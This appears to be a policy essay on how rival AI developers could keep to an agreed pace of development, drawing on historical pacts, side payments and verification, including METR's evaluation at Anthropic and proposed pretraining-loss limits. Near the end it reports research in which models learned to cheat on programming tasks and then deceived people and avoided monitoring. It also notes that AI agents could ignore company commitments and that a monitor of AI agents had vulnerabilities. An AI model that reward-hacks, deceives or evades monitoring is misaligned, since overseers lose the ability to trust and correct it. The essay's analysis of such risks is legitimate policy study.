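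The Inkatha Freedom Party nearly stayed out of the election. Its leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, governed KwaZulu, one of the territories that the apartheid government set aside for black South Africans. He wanted strong regional powers and a secure place for the Zulu king. He objected to deals between the ANC and the government, left the talks in 1993 and refused to take part in the vote. Fighting between his supporters and the ANC's had already killed thousands of people, and holding the election without him risked making it worse.

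Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and Lord Carrington, a former British foreign secretary, flew in to mediate two weeks before the vote. They left within days without starting, because Inkatha wanted them to consider postponing the election and the ANC and the government refused. One of their advisers, the Kenyan academic and former diplomat Washington Okumu, stayed behind. He had known Buthelezi for many years and warned him that the election would go ahead and leave him with nothing. On 19 April, a week before voting began, Buthelezi agreed to take part in return for recognition of the king's position. Officials had already printed the ballot papers, so they added Inkatha with a sticker.

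Okumu's success fits Kydd's first model well. He delivered bad news about the other side's resolve, and Buthelezi could believe it because it came from a friend. But the departure of two famous statesmen had just shown Buthelezi that nobody would move the election date, and he had only a few days left to decide. The timing may have helped Okumu succeed, and we can't tell how much of the success was due to Okumu himself.

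The agreement of 19 April also promised international mediation after the election on the remaining constitutional questions, but that mediation never took place. Okumu could help to obtain the promise, but neither he nor anyone else had undertaken to enforce it. Inkatha walked out of the constitutional talks over the broken promise in 1995. It did not return to war or leave the cabinet, probably in part because it had won control of its home province and had something to lose.

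### The White House as broker

No research applies these findings to the White House, which brokered the AI accord of September 2026, but they suggest that it has two strengths. It has leverage over all six signatories because the federal government buys their products, controls the export of Nvidia's chips and can support or oppose laws that bind them. It also has its own sources of information, including intelligence agencies and the companies' reports of security breaches.

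The White House also wants speed. ABC News reported in September that Trump had pushed back against calls for a slowdown, and that the White House does not want to lose the country's edge over China. Basu reported that Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology on the day he hosted the signing. Two weeks earlier, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sacks said their appeal would otherwise look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit themselves.

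This bias makes some of the White House's messages more believable than others. If officials told Google that its competitors' controls were working and everyone could press ahead, Google would learn little, because the officials would like that to be true. If they said a competitor's model was so dangerous that all six companies should stop training, Google should take the warning seriously. Kydd mentions related research that found advice is especially informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias.

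The White House also wanted an agreement to announce. Basu reports that Sacks treated the accord as if the job were done, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". A broker who is satisfied once the companies sign is poorly placed to assure one company that another intends to keep its word.

The White House meets one of Walter's three conditions for a guarantor, the strength to punish. Its interest in enforcing any limit on speed is doubtful, though it has a stronger interest in preventing accidents that would embarrass the president. It has shown little resolve so far, since it gave up nothing for the accord and did not commit to penalizing violations.

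Even a sincere president can change his mind, and he will eventually leave office. On his first day back in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, and a successor could drop the accord just as easily. Every company knows that Trump's term ends in January 2029 and can plan around that date. A developer deciding whether to rely on this White House faces a problem similar to the one in Laos and Vietnam, where outside forces that were due to leave did nothing to keep the peace. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo.

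The White House would be a poor adjudicator because its bias would give the losing side a reason to reject the verdict, even though bias can help a messenger. Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's movement, so Anthropic could reasonably doubt that it would get a fair hearing, and its competitors might expect a lenient one.

### Evaluators, institutes and other countries

Embedded evaluators could do part of all three jobs. Altman has said that OpenAI will follow Anthropic in admitting them, and ABC News reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. If the same organisation worked inside both companies, it could tell each whether the other was really preparing to slow down, without relying on their executives' word. Its reputation would be its main asset, which would give it some reason not to lie. But evaluators who badly want a slowdown may be tempted to overstate how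 ready each company is. They would also need both companies' permission to pass anything on, and competition law may limit what they can share.

Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017) divides the guarantees in peace agreements into verification, operational support and enforcement. AI evaluators can verify a company's compliance and perhaps help it repair its controls, but they can't punish it. They could also judge narrow technical disputes, such as whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold, but only if the company under examination can't choose or dismiss them.

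Government AI institutes have similar skills and don't depend on the companies for money. The British AI Security Institute already tests American models, and it could report on them or settle technical questions. But it has no authority over companies based in California, and its findings would have force only if the companies or the US government had agreed to accept them. An American institute would have a clearer route to enforcement, but it would answer to the same administration that wants AI developed quickly. A new minister or president can also change the purpose of such a body. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and dropped the word "safety".

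Third countries are better suited to mediating between the United States and China than between two American companies, which can talk to each other directly. A government on reasonable terms with both powers could carry proposals and host talks, but few could punish a breach. The Netherlands and Taiwan are partial exceptions, because advanced AI chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. They could in principle withhold supplies from a country or company that cheated, but both rely on American support and would be unlikely to use that power against the United States.

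An international body might make a better adjudicator than mediator. Amodei has suggested that a global standards body could one day test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to ABC News. According to Social Science Space's description of Beardsley's book, intergovernmental organisations and groups of several mediators do relatively poorly at securing long-term peace. That finding concerns brokering a settlement, so it doesn't rule out a technical body that applies rules the parties have already agreed. Such a body could tell Washington and Beijing whether a model had failed a test, but neither has offered to give it the power to make them withdraw the model.

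## Side payments and guarantees to those who give something up

A trusted guarantor can make a deal believable, but a party that expects to do well without the deal may still refuse to sign. The others then have to make signing more attractive to that party. They can do this with a side payment, which is something of value that a party receives in return for accepting a limit.

Pacts have used four main kinds of side payments and guarantees. Money includes subsidies and old debts that a new government agrees to pay. Office means cabinet seats or state jobs. Immunity shields people from prosecution for past acts. Legal protection protects people's interests in the future, for instance through a rule that the state won't take land without compensation.

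A side payment can be made in full at signing, or a little at a time and only while the recipient complies. Immunity usually comes at signing, because a ruler who fears prison won't leave office without it. Spanish companies, by contrast, received state credit that they stood to lose if they broke the Moncloa wage limit.

### Venezuela's pact and its oil money

Venezuela's Pact of Punto Fijo combined all four forms. The party leaders who signed it in October 1958 remembered how Acción Democrática, the largest party, had governed from 1945 to 1948 and fallen out with the Church, business and every other party before the army overthrew it. When the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fled in January 1958, Acción Democrática was again likely to win any free election, and everyone else wanted protection from it.

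Karl's *Petroleum and Political Pacts* describes what each group received. Before the pact, the provisional government paid bankers and industrialists $1.4 billion to settle the dictator's debts, although the contracts behind them were illegal and corrupt. Under the pact and its accompanying economic programme, the armed forces agreed to stay out of politics in return for modern equipment, better pay and an implicit promise that nobody would call them to account for the dictatorship. The Church got larger subsidies and more independence from the state. Industrialists got tariffs, state credit and a promise that the government would not expropriate them. The parties that signed would all share in ministries, state jobs and contracts, whoever won the election, and only the Communists got nothing.

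Business leaders had already supported the transition. When an air force general attempted a coup in July 1958, he offered the presidency to the industrialist Eugenio Mendoza, who declined. The main business federation threatened to shut down its members' firms if the army blocked the transition. Coppedge, in *Venezuela*, quotes Karl's summary of the bargain between Acción Democrática and business as "the right to rule for the right to make money".

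Most of these benefits arrived year by year, so an officer or factory owner who helped to bring down the new system would have risked losing the next instalment. Oil revenue funded the benefits. Karl reports that Venezuela had accumulated more foreign exchange between 1950 and 1957 than any country except West Germany. The state could therefore reward every important group without taking much from any other.

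That became harder after 1979, when a long economic decline began. Oil prices fell for several years in the 1980s, the government owed $35 billion, and in February 1983 it devalued the currency by nearly 40 per cent. In 1989 President Carlos Andrés Pérez abruptly cut back the state's role in the economy, and business leaders lost the favours they were used to. Riots broke out, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. Prices rose by 84.5 per cent that year. Soldiers attempted two coups in 1992, and in 1998 voters elected Hugo Chávez, who had led the first attempt.

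Falling oil income was only partly to blame. Coppedge dates the trouble to the boom of the 1970s, when Pérez, in his first term, spent and borrowed recklessly. Scholars have disagreed about whether oil or the agreements between parties sustained Venezuelan democracy. *Recent Venezuelan Political Studies* reports that many of the writers who had once considered both a blessing later saw them as a handicap. The two explanations are hard to separate because oil paid for the agreements. Still, a pact that survives for three decades on regular payments has done fairly well, though its signatories might have prepared better for a shortfall.

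### South Africa's sunset clauses

South Africa's negotiators put time limits on what they offered. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a Communist leader allied with the ANC, proposed a sunset clause under which the ANC would share power with the outgoing National Party for a fixed number of years. He also proposed protecting the jobs or pensions of white officials. He reasoned that the ANC had not defeated its opponents and that hostile soldiers and civil servants could wreck a new government from within.

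The final deal followed much of his plan. Alongside the five years of shared government, a sunset clause protected members of the army, police and civil service from replacement (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*). To receive amnesty, people who had committed political crimes had to apply to a commission and fully disclose what they had done. The commission refused most of the applications.

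De Klerk took his party out of the government in 1996, three years early, and no war followed. By then the ANC had controlled the army and the budget for two years. White South Africans still had the protection of the courts and the constitution, so they had little reason to fight over cabinet seats.

The guarantees did serious harm to other people. Albertus and Menaldo argue that the old regime largely controlled the transition, which helps explain why black South Africans still earned on average one-sixth as much as white citizens two decades later. The ANC's record in government, which they also criticise, must account for some of that gap. The shared cabinet ended on schedule or sooner, but the ownership of land and companies had no end date and changed much less.

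### Yemen's immunity deal

President Ali Abdullah Saleh, who had ruled in Yemen since 1978, signed a deal to give up the presidency in November 2011, after ten months of protests. The Gulf monarchies had drafted the deal, and he had backed out of signing it three times that spring. In January 2012 parliament granted him full immunity from prosecution. His deputy, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, became president the next month in an election with no other candidate.

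Saleh lost the presidency but remained head of the ruling party, which kept half the seats in the cabinet. His son still commanded the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of the army, and other relatives held senior posts in the security forces. Hadi removed them over the following year or so, but many officers stayed loyal to the family.

In September 2014 the Houthis, a rebel movement from the north, captured the capital. Saleh had fought six wars against them as president, but units loyal to him now stood aside or helped them. The United Nations Security Council did not freeze his assets and ban him from travelling until November, seven weeks after the city fell. By March 2015 Hadi had fled the capital and a coalition led by Saudi Arabia was bombing the country. The Houthis killed Saleh in 2017 when he tried to change sides again.

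Saleh would probably not have signed Yemen's transition agreement without immunity. The mistake was to grant it permanently, whatever he did next, while he kept a party and much of an army. Conditional immunity might have failed too, because someone would have had to arrest him if he broke the terms. The transition also had many other opponents, including the Houthis, who rejected the plan for a federal state.

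### Timing and the power that recipients keep

The timing of payments and the recipient's remaining power plausibly explain the differences between the three countries, though three cases are too few to prove a rule. A payment at signing gives the recipient a reason to sign but no reason to comply afterward. Regular payments give it a reason to comply for as long as the payer has the money. Once they stop, the outcome depends on how much harm the recipient can still do. Venezuela's army was as capable of a coup in 1992 as it had been in 1958, whereas South Africa's guarantees expired safely because the National Party had grown weaker while they were running out.

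This also helps to explain why an end date did less damage in South Africa than in Sudan. The South African party whose benefits expired had already given up command, while Sudan's generals still commanded the army.

An AI company that slows down could speed up again. This makes it more like Saleh in 2012 than de Klerk in 1996, which is a reason to be wary of paying it in advance.

### What it would cost to keep two developers pacing

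Timing matters a lot in the repeated game between two developers. Each developer gets 3 a period while both pace, which is worth 30 over the life of the agreement. Suppose the other developer notices cheating after one period, and the cheater has a 0.6 chance of winning a permanent lead before then. Cheating is then worth 14 + 36 × 0.6 = 35.6, so both developers would cheat.

Now suppose an outsider pays each developer an amount *s* at the end of every period in which it has kept to the agreement, and stops for good after a breach. The payments are worth 10*s* to a developer that complies and nothing to one that cheats. Pacing holds if

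30 + 10*s* ≥ 35.6,

so *s* must be at least 0.56, or about 19 per cent of what a developer earns by pacing. If the outsider paid at the start of each period, a cheater would collect once before anyone noticed, and the price would rise to about 0.62.

Paying the same money in advance would give each developer 5.6 at signing. That would raise the value of pacing from 30 to 35.6, but it would also raise the value of cheating from 35.6 to 41.2, because a cheater keeps the money. Cheating would still be worth 5.6 more than pacing, however large the advance. The advance would give a developer a reason to behave differently only if the developer had to return it after a breach.

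The price depends heavily on how likely cheating is to succeed and how long it stays hidden:

| Chance that cheating wins a permanent lead | Payment needed if others notice after one period | Payment needed if others notice after three periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.47 |

With a 0.6 chance, detecting a violation two periods sooner cuts the payment almost by half, so money spent on detection may achieve more than money paid to the developers.

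The two developers can't solve the problem by paying each other, because each needs 0.56 a period and equal payments cancel out. Payment could work if one of them is well behind. A developer with only a 0.2 chance of winning by cheating values cheating at 21.2. If it paid a stronger rival 0.56 a period, pacing would still be worth 24.4 to it, so it would prefer pacing. In practice, a company that paid a competitor to slow down would probably be breaking competition law. A wealthy outsider is a more realistic payer, but the developers would have to believe that it would still be willing to pay in five years.

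### What the companies stand to lose

Revenue is the easiest loss to measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. If the 3 in the game stood for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the payment of 0.56 would be about $3.1 billion a quarter for Anthropic alone. This conversion is crude because the payoffs also include things like a company's position in the race, but it suggests that few outsiders other than a large government could afford to pay in cash.

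Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate. It can pay for this only if it keeps growing.

Stock market listings have raised the financial stakes further. Musk's SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest listing on record, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). A private sale and additional shares brought the total to about $119.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026).

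Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027. In the meantime it is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). A limit that took effect this winter would therefore bind OpenAI just as it was trying to persuade the public to buy its shares. OpenAI might agree to the limit more readily after the listing, or if it also bound the companies that investors compare OpenAI with.

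A company's lead is harder to price and probably matters more. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The speed limits that Amodei wants would restrict what Anthropic has told investors it needs. The company tells those investors that pacing must be industry-wide. Cash would be poor compensation for losing the lead, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before it listed. A credible assurance that its competitors had also slowed down would be worth more.

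The remaining worry for a company that slowed down would be losing staff to its rivals. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. The company would want its rivals to promise not to recruit its researchers, but competition law generally forbids such promises between companies.

Shareholders may be less of an obstacle than one would expect from these sums. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote through a single special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh responsible AI development against investors' financial interests and could lawfully accept a limit that cost shareholders money. But the founders of these companies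 hold most of their wealth in their own companies' shares, so they may need as much persuading as any investor.

### What governments and rivals could offer

No research tests side payments to AI developers, so these judgements rest on the cases and the game.

A limit on liability would cap what a company owes when its AI causes harm. Victims would recover less unless taxpayers covered the rest, as the US government agreed to do for nuclear accidents in 1957. If the limit covered accidents that had already happened, it would repeat the mistake of Saleh's immunity. It could instead cover only harm that occurs while a company is keeping to the agreed pace, and lapse after a breach. But a company that owes less for accidents has less reason to prevent them, which works against the purpose of a safety agreement, so any cap should at least exclude reckless conduct.

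A single federal rule replacing the various state rules would save companies legal costs and protect them from stricter states. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic has backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois while also arguing for a federal standard. The states would give up some of their power, and their residents would lose whatever protection the federal rule left out. If Congress overrode the state laws outright, it would give companies the full benefit at signing, because it would need a new law to restore the state laws. It could instead exempt only developers that kept to the limit and let state law apply again to any that broke it. The government may already have weakened its bargaining position. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court without asking the companies to accept a limit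 in return.

A federal law could also include a guarantee that would cost taxpayers very little. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but only for four specific risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. A company on bad terms with the president might value those safeguards more than a subsidy.

Government contracts are easy to stop, and taxpayers pay for them. They are also small. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is about 1 per cent of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter. A government can also cancel contracts for reasons unrelated to the agreement. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026) includes the Pentagon among the risks the company disclosed to investors. A developer that had quarrelled with the government over something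 else would not count on being paid for keeping the agreement.

Access to computing power fits the game best as a side payment. A government that built data centres, or a cloud company acting under contract, could supply it month by month and cut off a cheater at once. Whoever owned the chips would bear the cost. Every developer wants more computing power, but supplying it would also speed up AI development. Restricting it to safety research or to serving existing customers would help only partly, because a company could move its own chips from that work to training. The payment would be safe only if inspectors could see how the company was using all its chips.

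The companies could pay for shared safety research themselves. Once a rival has learned a method, the others can't take it back, but they can withhold the next one. Losing access to future methods is probably too small a penalty to stop a company from breaking the agreement if it sees a real chance of permanent victory. But sharing the research is cheap, and it makes the rivals safer even if the agreement later fails.

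None of these looks large enough to stop a developer from cheating if it is likely to win that way, but several together might persuade a wavering developer to comply. Computing power and a conditional liability cap seem the most useful because whoever provides them can withdraw them after a breach, but they also need the strictest conditions.

Developers could also promise something to whoever loses, as Punto Fijo's signatories did when they shared out ministries before they knew the election result. Google already has a little of this protection, because it owns part of Anthropic and would gain something if Anthropic won. Such a stake makes losing less damaging, but it doesn't give the winner a reason to slow down.

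### Whether payments reward incumbents

Paying companies to reduce a danger they created looks a lot like rewarding them for creating it. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, since the law would require its competitors to adopt testing and auditing it already does. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The history of pacts partly supports these critics. Albertus and Menaldo found that outgoing rulers in many countries wrote immunities and other advantages into constitutions that outlasted them. Payments could also encourage other companies to become dangerous enough to qualify for them.

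But refusing to compensate those who give something up is also risky. In 1948 Venezuela's Acción Democrática had a large majority but few allies, and ten years of military rule followed. If the leading AI companies can keep racing and no government is willing to stop them, they may not sign a deal that gives them nothing. A government that is willing to impose a limit by law has much less need to compensate them.

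Much also depends on the terms of the payments. Amodei's proposed testing rules would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small companies the expense. Payments could likewise be open to every developer that reached the frontier and accepted the limit, including one founded next year. They could last as long as the limit does, since ending them sooner would remove a developer's reason to comply while it could still gain by cheating, and continuing them longer would mean the public was paying for nothing.

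The objection is strongest against permanent gifts, such as a blanket liability shield or an unconditional override of state laws, and weaker against benefits a company must keep earning. Even those would make rich companies somewhat richer, and a government that agreed to them would owe the public an explanation of why it had not simply passed a law.

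## Detecting a breach

Payments that stop after a breach are useful only if somebody notices the breach. Breaches were often easy to notice in Spain, but an AI company can train a model in a building its rivals never enter.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It starts with a definition of a breach that both parties would apply in the same way. A promise to "slow down" is too vague. A promise to train no model using more than a stated amount of computing power before July is better, but the companies would still have to settle whether several training runs that feed into one model count together, and whether the limit covers experiments.

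Somebody must find a breach while the other developers can still respond, because slow detection makes cheating worthwhile. Inspections must also protect the inspected company's secrets. If inspectors revealed how Anthropic trains its models, its rivals could skip months of research, and the inspection would speed up the race.

Monitors also make mistakes. Suppose a company breaks the agreement in one of every ten quarters, and its monitor catches 90 per cent of breaches but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of honest quarters. Over 100 quarters, the monitor would catch nine of the ten breaches and wrongly accuse the company nine times, so half of its accusations would be false. If rivals went back to racing at every alarm, they would soon destroy an agreement that the company was mostly keeping. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before any punishment.

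### The Goldstone Commission

South Africa had a monitor with strong powers during its transition. In September 1991 the government, the ANC, Inkatha and other organisations signed the National Peace Accord, which set codes of conduct for political parties and the police. The next month President de Klerk appointed the judge Richard Goldstone to lead a commission of inquiry into political violence. Many people suspected that a "third force" inside the security services was secretly stirring up the fighting, and the accusations peaked after the Boipatong massacre in June 1992.

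The law establishing the commission let its investigators enter premises and seize documents without the army's consent. On 11 November 1992 they raided the offices of Pan Afrik Industrial Investment Consultants, a front company for a military intelligence unit called the Directorate of Covert Collection. According to South African History Online's *Notorious role of Ferdi Barnard is disclosed*, the files they took showed that the unit had employed Barnard, a convicted murderer, and that parts of the army were involved in illegal activities.

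The raid worked because a judge ran the commission and the generals could not veto where it looked. Requesting the files instead would have given the unit time to get rid of them.

The investigation that followed was much weaker. De Klerk gave it to General Pierre Steyn, second-in-command of the defence force under investigation. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's report on the SABC website, Steyn reported on 20 December that several parts of the force, including army intelligence and the special forces, had taken part in illegal or unauthorised activity. Twenty-three members of military and army intelligence lost their jobs. About 60 employees of the front company lost theirs a few weeks later, according to *Mandela Finally Gets Intelligence Report* (Flanagan, 1994).

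De Klerk acted without the full investigation that Steyn had recommended. *Statement by Dr Alex Boraine, Vice-Chairperson of the TRC* adds that people destroyed documents throughout Steyn's inquiry, against his orders. Steyn believed that the police and army were putting more effort into cover-ups and finding leaks than into gathering evidence.

By July 1994 nobody from military intelligence had faced prosecution, and Goldstone had never received a copy of Steyn's findings. De Klerk told parliament that no written report existed, but *Dirty Tricks Report Did It Exist Or Not* (Flanagan, 1994) pointed out that this contradicted what Steyn had told the press. The unit had survived with only a partial purge, according to the Mail & Guardian's *What Modise didn't know about DDC* (1994). Years later the Truth and Reconciliation Commission suggested that de Klerk had covered up for three generals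 by refusing to investigate them, The Independent reported. One of the three, Georg Meiring, had gone on to command the new South Africa's armed forces.

Secrecy may also have hurt innocent people. Some former employees of the front company denied doing anything illegal and demanded that the government release Steyn's report so they could clear their names.

Goldstone's powers got his investigators into the building, but the side under investigation then decided how to respond to their findings. No source applies this history to AI, but it suggests that a monitor of AI companies would need the right to arrive unannounced, that the companies would have to preserve their records, and that the findings should go to somebody the companies do not control. It also suggests that the monitor should look beyond senior management. A chief executive could make a promise sincerely while a research team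 ignores it, and this summer's break-ins suggest that a group of AI agents could ignore it too.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September Amodei and then Altman promised to let embedded evaluators into their companies. These evaluators are the closest thing AI companies have to Goldstone's investigators, but they would enter by invitation, and the company could withdraw it.

The most detailed example of such work began a month before Amodei's promise, when METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept a small team inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores,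 computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear answers. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

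The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI models into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. It was more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

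Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the redacted material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

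METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. So the public knows roughly what is missing, which is more than South Africans knew about Steyn's report.

Anthropic's reason is fair, and it would cause even more trouble in a pact, because the evidence that would best convince OpenAI that Anthropic was keeping to a limit is largely what would help OpenAI overtake it. One solution is for an evaluator to see everything and tell rivals only whether the company has complied. The rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgement. This would be easier if they chose the evaluator jointly and it kept the full evidence under seal, for an adjudicator to open in a dispute.

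METR's access was also limited. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR did describe its access to internal data as "unprecedented", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about this. A pact would depend on such a check, since the case for pacing is that companies will spend the extra time on safety.

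METR acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one member of its team a job, which they declined. METR has still criticised Anthropic. In May, it judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A pact should not rely on an evaluator's willingness to risk losing access, so its monitor needs a right of access that no signatory can cancel.

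OpenAI has had a shorter inspection. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks there testing the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not confirmed this.

One-off assessments are also slow. METR's lasted eleven weeks, and Anthropic's current delay may last only six. An inspection as long as METR's would finish after a six-week pause had ended. Evaluators already on site when a pause begins could check it much faster.

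### When a threshold falls inside the margin of error

The assessment also showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy includes a warning threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, the company reaches it when its models improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

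In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version in which Anthropic expressed more doubt, giving a central estimate just below 2 and writing that the true figure might plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

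Opinions still differ on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already done so. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it, while the company says in its prospectus that it "may imminently" do so.

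When the threshold is 2 and the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, honest people can disagree for months about whether the threshold has been crossed. Such a disagreement could end a pact, because a rival would have to decide whether to stop complying before the question was settled. The signatories would do better to name in advance the person whose estimate counts, and to start closer inspections well below the limit.

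### Pachocki's proposed limit

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a more exact measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for the company's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how pretraining loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text, and a lower loss means the model is a better predictor. Perplexity, which is e raised to the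 power of the loss, carries the same information.

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. This proposal looks more like a pact than anything in the White House accord, because each company would accept a limit on what it could build.

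A loss figure can still measure progress after models answer every question on a test correctly, and it also registers progress that comes from better methods rather than more chips. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than the 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI took the measurements may explain the shape of the graph, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

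Pachocki also listed problems with using loss as a measure. Figures from different companies are hard to compare, a given loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it does not reflect anything done after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were too urgent to delay.

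### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He then gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, summarises:

1. Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score.
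2. A company can move the figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.
3. A limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
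| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have let OpenAI build o3, the most capable of the four, and stopped it from building GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

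The third drawback is that companies would plausibly put their effort where the rule did not apply. Reinforcement learning has its own dangers because a model may learn to get a high score by cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's article, describes Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and avoid monitoring.

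Manipulation of the figure itself is probably the easiest problem to reduce. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would spot this trick at once, and Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors who read the training methods and data could catch subtler ones. But some cases would be unclear. A company might have good scientific reasons to switch to a training method that does not aim at predicting the next word, and its loss figure would then no longer mean what it used to.

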